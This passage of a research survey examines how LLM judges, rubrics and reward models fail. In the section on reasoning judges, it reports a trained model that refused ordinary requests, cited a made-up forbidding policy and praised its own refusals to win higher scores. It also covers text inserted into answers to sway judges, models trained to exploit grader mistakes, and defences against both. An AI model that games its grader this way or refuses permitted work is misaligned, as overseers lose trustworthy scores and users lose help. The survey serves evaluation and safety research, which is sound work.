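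These figures come only from replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People labelled those replies and considered 78% of them harmless. This selection removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the figures don't show that safety judges are near chance on everything. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 are obvious refusals and 1,000 are difficult. A judge that is right about all the refusals and 55% of the rest is 95.5% accurate overall. The same judge can therefore have high agreement in validation and near-chance accuracy in the audit.

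The difficult replies still matter most, because they decide whether an attack counts as successful. One attack, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In one comparison, best-of-N seemed to be the most successful attack, although nobody had designed it to fool the judge. After the researchers corrected for false alarms, it was the least successful.

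The audit did not test recent frontier models as judges or any classifiers released since 2025. These may do better, but high agreement on an ordinary test set would not be good evidence that they do.

### What a clearer policy could repair

A clearer policy could settle disagreements about what counts as harmful. The audit's human labellers counted any attempt to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Zhang's prompts for the same benchmark required specific, actionable information. Malware that doesn't run could meet the first definition but not the second, and one sentence in a policy would be enough to specify which one the judge should use.

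This kind of mismatch can't explain most of StrongREJECT's false alarms, though. The human labellers had the broader definition and still cleared 78% of the replies it flagged. The judge must have flagged those replies for some other reason, and a better definition won't fix errors that come from misreading the text.

Mu's results on grader size support this. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 94% across graders given the same policy and propositions. The researchers may have tuned the wording for the largest grader, which would exaggerate the gap, but a clear question evidently doesn't make up for a weak grader. Wording can also change verdicts when the definition of harm stays fixed, as in Zhang's experiment on HarmBench.

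A developer needs human labels for outputs from the system the overseer will monitor. The sample should include some outputs the overseer passed, because labelling only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed harms.

### When the rules run out

Meehl's broken-leg problem also applies to detailed policies, because nobody can foresee every case. A capable model that understands the reasons for a rule might handle a new case better than one that has only the rule. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, makes this argument about how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI wants them to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The revision organises the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of that behaviour, around five values, including faithfulness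 to human intent and harm minimisation.

The revision still uses rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers its philosophy similar to the previous version's and contrasts its "principles and rules of action" with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The new text also warns against a model that privately decides what a person really wants.

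OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had defended explicit rules a few months earlier. It accepts that some rules become unnecessary as models improve. For example, newer models show their working on hard calculations without being told to. But it argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values are right, and that people can't debate or correct a boundary that exists only in a model's judgement.

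A developer could consistently want a chatbot to use its judgement and a grader to follow a narrow rubric, because the two have different jobs. The chatbot has to respond to whatever a user asks, and it can ask for clarification or offer an alternative. The grader has to apply one standard to thousands of outputs, in a way that other people can check.

OpenAI did roughly this when it measured how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with its own short rubric. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under its rubric, anything other than a single haiku fails. GPT-5 Thinking receives the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the reply five times from 1 to 7. The reply passes only if the median score is 6 or 7.

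Guo and Wolfe say that the Spec should be enough in theory, but that adding the rubrics made grading more accurate in practice. They don't report by how much, and their work predates the October revision. Their account is still direct testimony from a developer that a strong model graded better with a specific rubric added than with a long general document alone.

Nobody can write a rubric in advance for every live conversation an overseer monitors, so the case for relying on judgement is stronger there. For grey areas, OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to its purpose. An overseer could use a similar list to reach an overall verdict when no specific rule applies. However, OpenAI proposes these lists for guiding behaviour and hasn't reported testing them in grading.

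## Adversarial tests of judges and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used answers that weren't written to fool the grader, but an overseer may have to grade work by people or models that gain from a higher score. An adversarial test changes an answer in a way that doesn't improve it and checks whether its score rises. Explicit criteria could help the grader resist such changes by giving it something definite to look for, but they also show an attacker what the grader rewards.

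### Separating manipulation from improvement

A score can also rise because the change made the answer better. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, therefore subtract any real change in quality. Their test framework, RobustJudge, calculates this for each answer and takes the average:

manipulation = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before).

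The judge scores out of 10, so multiplying by 0.1 puts its scores on the same scale as quality, which runs from 0 to 1. For translations and summaries, a program called BLEURT estimates quality by comparing the text with a reference. Here are three invented changes to a poor translation:

| Change | Judge's score | Quality | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds text aimed at the judge | 3 → 8 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.50 |
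| Corrects the translation | 3 → 8 | 0.40 → 0.90 | 0 |
| Adds text that spoils the translation | 3 → 3 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.05 |

The first two changes raise the score equally, but only the first is manipulation. The third doesn't raise the score, but it still gets a positive result because the judge didn't detect the damage. This matters because RobustJudge counts any positive result as a successful pointwise attack.

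The quality estimates are also imperfect. BLEURT's scores agreed well with human ratings on 200 outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But in a check of the program that measures code quality, the score changed in 23% of cases where people saw no change.

### Fifteen attacks on model judges

Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks on eight tasks, including translation, summarising, programming and mathematics. A small model wrote a deliberately poor answer to each question, and people confirmed its faults. The attacker could change only this answer, not the judge's instructions, and couldn't see a competing answer. Some attacks, though, assumed that the attacker knew the judge's prompt and scoring rules.

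Some attacks add text addressed to the judge, some search automatically for changes that raise the score, and others submit empty or repetitive answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, also describes attacks that use the judge as a tool instead of targeting it.

The strongest attack combined several kinds of added text. It succeeded in 94.55% of translation cases when four judges scored answers one at a time. When the judges compared the poor answer with a good reference, they failed to choose the reference in 51.06% of cases. Automated searches did less well, although Li and colleagues limited their running time.

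The gap between 94.55% for pointwise grading and 51.06% for pairwise grading doesn't show that pairwise grading is safer, because the two figures measure success differently. A pointwise attack needs only a result above zero, while a pairwise attack has to make a bad answer beat a good one. The pairwise figure also has no baseline, so it includes comparisons the judge would have got wrong without any attack.

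A high success rate can also go with a small effect. Seven attacks on GPT-5 as a judge succeeded 82.8% of the time on average, but raised its scores by an average of only 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of 10. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was more vulnerable, with a 92.1% success rate and a rise of about 2.6 points. Even a one-point rise could lead an overseer with a pass mark to accept an answer that should fail. None of the judges is a current frontier model, but the strongest judges tested had no consistent advantage over the weaker ones.

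The task made a large difference. These are the pairwise failure rates, averaged over three attacks and four judges:

| Task | Judge didn't choose the reference |
|---|---|
| Summarising code | 74.0% |
| Summarising text | 69.6% |
| Writing code | 61.7% |
| Translating code | 44.9% |
| Translating text | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and factual knowledge | 28.3–30.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest that judges are easier to fool when they have to weigh qualities such as fluency and completeness than when an answer is simply right or wrong. This is plausible and favours specific criteria, but it is hard to confirm without a baseline, because judges may find good summaries harder to recognise even when there is no attack. Individual judges also differed widely from the averages. In mathematics, the rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

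### Defences inside and outside the prompt

A developer can try to protect a judge by changing its prompt or by processing the answer before the judge sees it. Li and colleagues compared eight defences on translation. For the three detectors, the table's last column gives the share of good answers accepted. For the rest, it shows how well the judge's normal scores were preserved. The first row is calculated from their results.

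| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions on both sides of the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Extra instructions to resist manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured format with filtered markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Separate model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
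| The same filter, applied to short sections | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Breaking words into different pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |

The three defences that only added or rearranged instructions and markers didn't reduce attack success. The structured format, which had its own higher baseline, may have helped slightly. It reduced attack success by 6.5 points, but the effect varied so much between language pairs that it could be zero.

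The other four defences at least halved the success rate, but they had serious drawbacks. The separate detector rejected a third of good answers, and this share varied widely between language pairs. At these rates, if an overseer received 10,000 answers and 100 of them contained an attack, the detector would prevent about 32 successful attacks and reject 3,300 good answers. Such a detector is useful only if a missed attack would be extremely harmful, or if a person or a slower check can review what it flags.

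Li and colleagues call this detector the best overall because it has the lowest average of two percentages, the attacks that succeed and the normal grading lost. Its average is 30.3%, slightly worse than the 29.9% that using no defence would score. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defences, so these success rates may understate how often an attacker who knows which defence is in use would succeed.

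### Roles and criteria in the judge's prompt

Li and colleagues also divided nine published judge prompts into components, including the judge's role and the evaluation criteria. But they only compared three complete prompts under attack, and all three contain a role, so the comparison doesn't show whether a persona or a rubric gives better protection. The table gives the share of translation comparisons in which the judge didn't choose the reference, averaged over three attacks.

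| Judge | Role, no criteria | Role, criteria and explanation | Same components, plus the judge's own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.0% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 44.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the role or the criteria. It never compares prompts with and without the role, and it adds the criteria along with a request for an explanation and other wording changes. The results don't suggest a simple benefit from criteria either, since failures fell for two judges and rose for the other two.

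They then tuned a prompt by replacing one component at a time. The final version describes the judge as "an expert evaluator", lists four general criteria and has the judge write its own answer first. It reduced the failure rate to 17.5% for Mistral and 3.6% for Qwen. For OpenChat, the judge they had used for tuning, the rate rose from 2.1% with the starting prompt to 6.1%. They report only the final version, so the effect of each component is unknown.

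A test of Alibaba's commercial service PAI-Judge suggests that scoring several criteria does not by itself protect a judge from manipulation. PAI-Judge scores accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness. Standard attacks hardly affected it, but adding irrelevant text moved the overall score of one flawed answer between about 4 and 8 out of 10. This single example can't show how common the problem is.

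### Reward models and reworded answers

Many reward models output a single score and take no instructions or criteria as input. Their standard comes entirely from training examples, so they may have learned to reward features that merely accompanied good answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos and different formatting, to pairs of answers from RewardBench. The changes kept the meaning, or at least gave no reason to reverse the ranking.

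All ten reward models tested, which were among the best of early 2025, lost accuracy. Some changes pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer had always appeared in one format and the wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had been relying partly on the format. Of the seven models that output a single number, the most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

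Wu and colleagues then trained a more robust model, using paraphrases of the training answers. The training penalised both errors in the score and differences between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase:

penalty = (score − correct score)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)².

A larger α puts more weight on consistency. The table compares the resulting model with one trained in the usual way, by the percentage of pairs each model ranks correctly.

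| Type of question | Usual training, original | Usual training, changed | Robust training, original | Robust training, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Robust training improved accuracy on the changed answers by about three to four points in three categories, even though most of the changes weren't paraphrases. On safety, it lowered accuracy on both the original and changed answers, perhaps because the training data had no examples aimed at safety. Developers of a safety overseer would need to add such examples before relying on this method.

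Paraphrasing alone did less damage than most of the other changes. It lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the category, with the smallest loss in mathematics and code. This helps explain the more favourable finding in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where reward models mostly kept their preferences after a model reworded all the answers. The better answers in that benchmark also met specific requirements that the worse ones missed, so wording was less likely to decide the result.

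Reward models can also give different rewards when the task is reworded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded the instruction given to a robot but kept the robot's behaviour the same. Models trained to give rewards were more consistent than general models that read text and images, and size alone didn't solve the inconsistency.

### Answers that meet a criterion without deserving to

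An attacker who knows the rubric can write an answer that meets its wording but misses its purpose. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. One model wrote 500 answers for each criterion, trying to score highly while violating its intent. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 10, and a third, which didn't see the scores, judged whether each high-scoring answer was genuine or an exploit. The fool rate is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and were judged exploits.

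The researchers compared rubrics from six automatic methods, most of which derive general criteria from people's choices between answers. The second column shows how often a typical criterion was relevant to the questions in one of the four datasets.

| Method | Criteria relevant | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 3% | 0.32 | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 82% | 0.58 | 33.0% |
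| CritiQ | 75% | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 58% | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 40% | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 63% | 0.56 | 51.7% |

Agreement among judges did not reliably indicate safety. AgentEval and Inverse CAI had the highest agreement, but their fool rates differed by almost 19 points.

Roy and colleagues argue that concrete criteria are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a precise target. If a criterion requires claims to rest on evidence, an answer can look well supported without containing any real evidence. But a low fool rate doesn't prove that a vague rubric is safe. It is hard to say that an answer violates the intent of "helpful", so the third model may have been less likely to label any answer an exploit. Another likely reason for Auto-Rubric's low rate is that its criteria rarely applied to the question.

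The third model also made mistakes. On 42 human-labelled answers, it called 22 exploits, and a majority of annotators agreed on 16 of these. It missed three other exploits. If the same error rates held in the main test, the true fool rate would be about 40% rather than 46.4%. The sample is too small for a reliable correction, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Repairing a rubric before an attack

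Roy and colleagues used the successful exploits to edit their own rubric. A model made the edits from a fixed list of repairs, such as stating that a surface feature earns no credit or capping the score of an answer with a serious error. The edits reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement among judges. A version that allowed a larger drop in agreement reduced the fool rate to 29.9%.

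These repairs made the rubric harder to exploit but no better at predicting which answers people preferred. Accuracy was 65.0% before the repairs and 64.9% after the first version. General rubrics like these added little accuracy. When Kimi K2.5 chose between answers directly, it was right 70.3% of the time without a rubric and 70.5% with the best one.

Rubrics written for individual questions leave more room for improvement. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the name. In the paper's method, one model looks for such answers, another confirms that the fault is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

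The rubrics' average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. Asking for stronger criteria without writing any faulty answers gave only 71.7%, so the faulty answers seem to matter. However, the same model played all three roles and may have the same blind spots in each.

Accuracy on pairs also can't show whether the revised rubrics contain unnecessary requirements like those Asgari and colleagues found, so a developer should test a repaired rubric on good answers as well as attacks.

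### Protection from outside the prompt

Explicit criteria make some kinds of manipulation harder. If a rubric checks a fact, an answer that gets the fact wrong can't get full marks, as long as the judge applies the check correctly. But the judge reads the criteria and the answer as one text, so an attack in the answer can influence how it applies every criterion.

A decision rule in code is harder to influence because the answer can't change the calculation. Suppose an answer fails three checks, all checks must pass, and added text has a 50% chance of changing each "no" to a "yes". If the three effects are independent, the answer passes 12.5% of the time. If all three replies change together, the answer passes 50% of the time, and splitting the judgement gives no protection. None of these experiments measured which case is more realistic.

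Criteria are also of little use if the judge doesn't respond properly to the answer. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier on rubric text alone, without the answers, and it predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. Some of this is expected, because some criteria are hard for any answer to meet. But the same judge often kept its verdict when the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion, so difficulty can't fully explain the result.

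The most dependable protection is a check that doesn't rely on the judge's reading, such as a program that runs submitted code or compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. Text added to sway the judge has no effect on the result. Li and colleagues recommend combining such checks with the model's judgement. For work that no program can check, a developer can use a separate detector and have people review the answers it flags and a sample of those it passes.

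The rubric also needs protection. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that small changes to a rubric's text can shift verdicts in one area while benchmark scores stay the same. Restricting who can edit the rubric and recording each version, as RULERS does with its hash, would make such changes easier to detect.

A persona provides none of these protections and can add errors. A model in training can also find by trial and error answers that exploit its grader, without a human designing the attack.

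## Experiments that train a model against its grader

A grader can resist a fixed set of attacks and still have weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Training is harder on a grader because the trained model keeps trying new answers and learns from every score. In GRPO, the training method in most of the experiments below, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the grader scores them all. Each answer's advantage is

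(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, whatever the reason for their scores. If one answer happens to contain a phrase that the grader overrates, slightly more of the later answers will contain it and get the same boost.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the harm from grading errors depends more on their structure than on their frequency. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test when 40% of the training questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model's training collapsed with 30% reversed. In a second study, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%,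 compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

Models in the second study didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time. A more consistent grader is therefore not always safer in training, because a model can more easily learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time. Both studies used checkers with an answer key, so they can't show how common such errors are in graders that apply rubrics.

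### The reward from a rubric

Most rubric rewards are a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also allows criteria that describe faults, which have negative weights:

reward = (weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets + weights of the faults that it avoids, without their minus signs) / total of all the weights, without their minus signs.

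Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has these three criteria:

- Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes (weight 5).
- Says to see a doctor if the burn blisters, and explains why (weight 3).
- Recommends putting butter on the burn (weight −2).

An answer that says only to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault. Its reward is (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

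The model could raise this reward from 0.7 to the full 1.0 by adding "see a doctor if it blisters" without a reason, if the grader mistakenly overlooks the missing explanation. The model could also add three paragraphs of other first-aid advice, some of it false. The reward would stay at 0.7 even if the grader applied every criterion correctly, because the rubric has no criterion against false or irrelevant advice. Mahmoud's experiment examines both problems.

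### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

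Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The table shows the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

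These shares cover only criteria on which the verdict had just changed, where a grader is more likely to be wrong, so they are not ordinary error rates. The rise under the weak grader could also be due to genuine improvements running out, which would leave mostly errors among the new credits.

HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, provides a separate check. The model trained on medical prompts with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training against the weak grader therefore helped at first, but continuing undid about a fifth of the gain. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once, but the share of rejected credits rose by a similar 25 points when they trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

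A fixed test could easily have missed how different the two graders were. On criteria that human experts had labelled, GPT-4o-mini scored a macro F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B. The panel members scored 79 to 81, so the panel is also an imperfect standard.

### Three ways to get undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here use the burn rubric.

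- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the grader accepts some of them. The answer says to see a doctor about blisters but doesn't explain why.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The grader credits something that the answer never states. The answer says to cool the burn, and the grader assumes that this means 20 minutes under running water.
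- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The grader accepts something related in place of what the criterion requires. The answer recommends ice, and the grader accepts it as running water.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading prompt already said to credit a criterion only if the answer met all its parts, so repeating that instruction would probably not help much. Splitting each compound criterion into separate checks might prevent many errors of the first type, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. The grading prompt in every run also opened with the persona "You are an expert evaluator", so the persona's effect is unknown.

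They also propose a way to decide when to stop training without a panel of expensive judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much less likely the same answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

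### When the rubric favours worse answers

A better grader didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. The panel compared answers from the original model and from the one trained on medical prompts with the strong grader. When the panel members used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7:

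| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. Criteria that did so carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against faults that they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. An extra sentence may meet another content criterion, and it lowers the score only if it breaks one of the few criteria against faults. For example, the trained model met 60% of the criteria that ask for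 a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, and it could do so by using the same stock phrase in every answer.

This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more criteria that penalize faults, which would be the obvious next experiment.

The judges without the prompt-specific rubrics are also an imperfect standard. Their prompt described them as "an expert medical response evaluator" and defined score levels for the five qualities in the table, so they had both a persona and a general rubric. The prompt included instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The result is therefore a disagreement between two rubrics, one of which explicitly penalises length.

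The instruction to count errors matters because longer answers usually contain more of them. In a separate analysis of individual claims, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to have more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. Part of the drop in factual correctness may therefore come from the answers being longer. Counting errors still isn't an unreasonable standard, since a patient could be worse off with six false statements than with two.

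Mahmoud and colleagues didn't collect human ratings of the answers as a whole, which would settle whether the judges are right. The judges are probably right that the answers got worse overall, since few readers would want a medical answer that is nearly three times as long and less relevant. The size of the decline is less certain. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's answers grew by only two-thirds, the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02.

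### Changing the criteria or combining judges

Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric, which suggests varying the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable.

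GPT-4o-mini was again the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. With dropout, which left out half the criteria, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It helped less in medicine, where it raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.

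A model can still exploit a requirement that appears in several similar criteria. If each of three such criteria is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises that chance to 50%, and doing so further improved Claude's scores.

Another approach is to combine judges. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same kind of rubric reward from five different judges, and found that the choice of judge alone produced a large spread in results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. The paper's method gives confident judges more weight and ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly. Training with it beat training with any one judge on HealthBench and on a test of difficult science questions. Using disagreement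 this way is more practical than rewriting the rubric until the judges agree.

### Planting a bias and timing its exploitation

A grader usually has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, scores each answer against a rubric and adds a bonus if a second judge finds a chosen feature:

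training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases that bless the user, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on an instruction-following task and on HealthBench. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

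| Task | Planted preference | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessings | not observed | | |
| Health | Blessings | step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
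| Health | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Format | not observed | | |

With no planted bias, the final scores were 33.3 on instructions and 47.4 on health, so exploitation lowered the model's score by 3 to 11 points. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each task, the model began exploiting a feature sooner when its odds ratio was higher. This makes sense because training on the task already favours a feature that tends to accompany good answers, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

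Self-praise took the longest to appear on both tasks and did the most damage. A developer who stopped a trial run after 400 steps would have seen no sign of it. The two runs without exploitation might also have developed it if they had run longer.

The planted bonus is large and perfectly consistent, so a model might take longer to exploit a natural bias. The rubric score also came from a language model and is "clean" only in that it excludes the planted bonus. CHERRL is more useful for testing detectors. An AI agent that read the training logs without seeing the separate scores placed the start of exploitation within 20 steps of the reference point on average. A persona that made a judge favour a certain tone could act as this kind of bias, but CHERRL didn't test personas.

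### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), treating GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, some with reasoning and some without, then used these models as judges to train others.

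Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up with high rewards from that judge but low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Using larger judges only delayed this, and adding rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt didn't prevent it. On a fixed test, the rubrics had raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from an alpha of 0.42 to 0.61 before the judge was fine-tuned, and from 0.88 to 0.90 afterward. The judge still gave one overall score from 0 to 9, so the experiment tested a rubric with a holistic verdict, not a checklist with a decision rule.

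Models trained against the reasoning judges also got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, but when the researchers read the answers of one such model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a made-up policy that forbade them, and add text praising the refusal. The judge prompt already marked where the answer began and ended and included an instruction to look for manipulation. Further changes to the prompt didn't help GPT-OSS-120B detect the trick.

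The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5. On difficult technical prompts, the model scored only 39%. A different model, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical prompts, partly by adding invented requirements to the user's request and then meeting them.

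The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an alpha of 0.89, almost the same as the larger judge with rubrics, yet the two led to very different behaviour in training. Liu and colleagues also show a weakness in all experiments that use a stronger model as the standard, including Mahmoud's. A trained model may fool the stronger judge too, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers.

### Checklists as rewards

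There is also substantial evidence for checklists. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a weighted checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. The same model scored two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item, and a program also checked items that code could verify exactly, such as whether a required word was present. The answer with the higher weighted average counted as better, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was then trained on the pairs whose scores differed most.

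On RewardBench, the checklist was less accurate than two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning. On safety it scored 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. On difficult chat its accuracy was between theirs. But the results were different when each grader chose the training pairs. The table gives the trained model's scores on five benchmarks. The "plain judge" is the same 72-billion-parameter model with general criteria and no checklist.

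| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Plain judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five scores, though the gain on IFEval was negligible. It did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows specific instructions. A checklist drawn from the instruction is well suited to teaching that skill. Skywork did better on the other two, which test general helpfulness, so the paper's title is too broad.

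The plain judge is the more informative comparison for a designer because it uses the same model as the checklist grader and almost the same prompt. Training on the plain judge's choices lowered all five scores. The checklist method also used the programs, but without them the trained model still met every constraint in 73.8% of FollowBench cases on average, compared with 71.4% before training and 75.3% with the full method.

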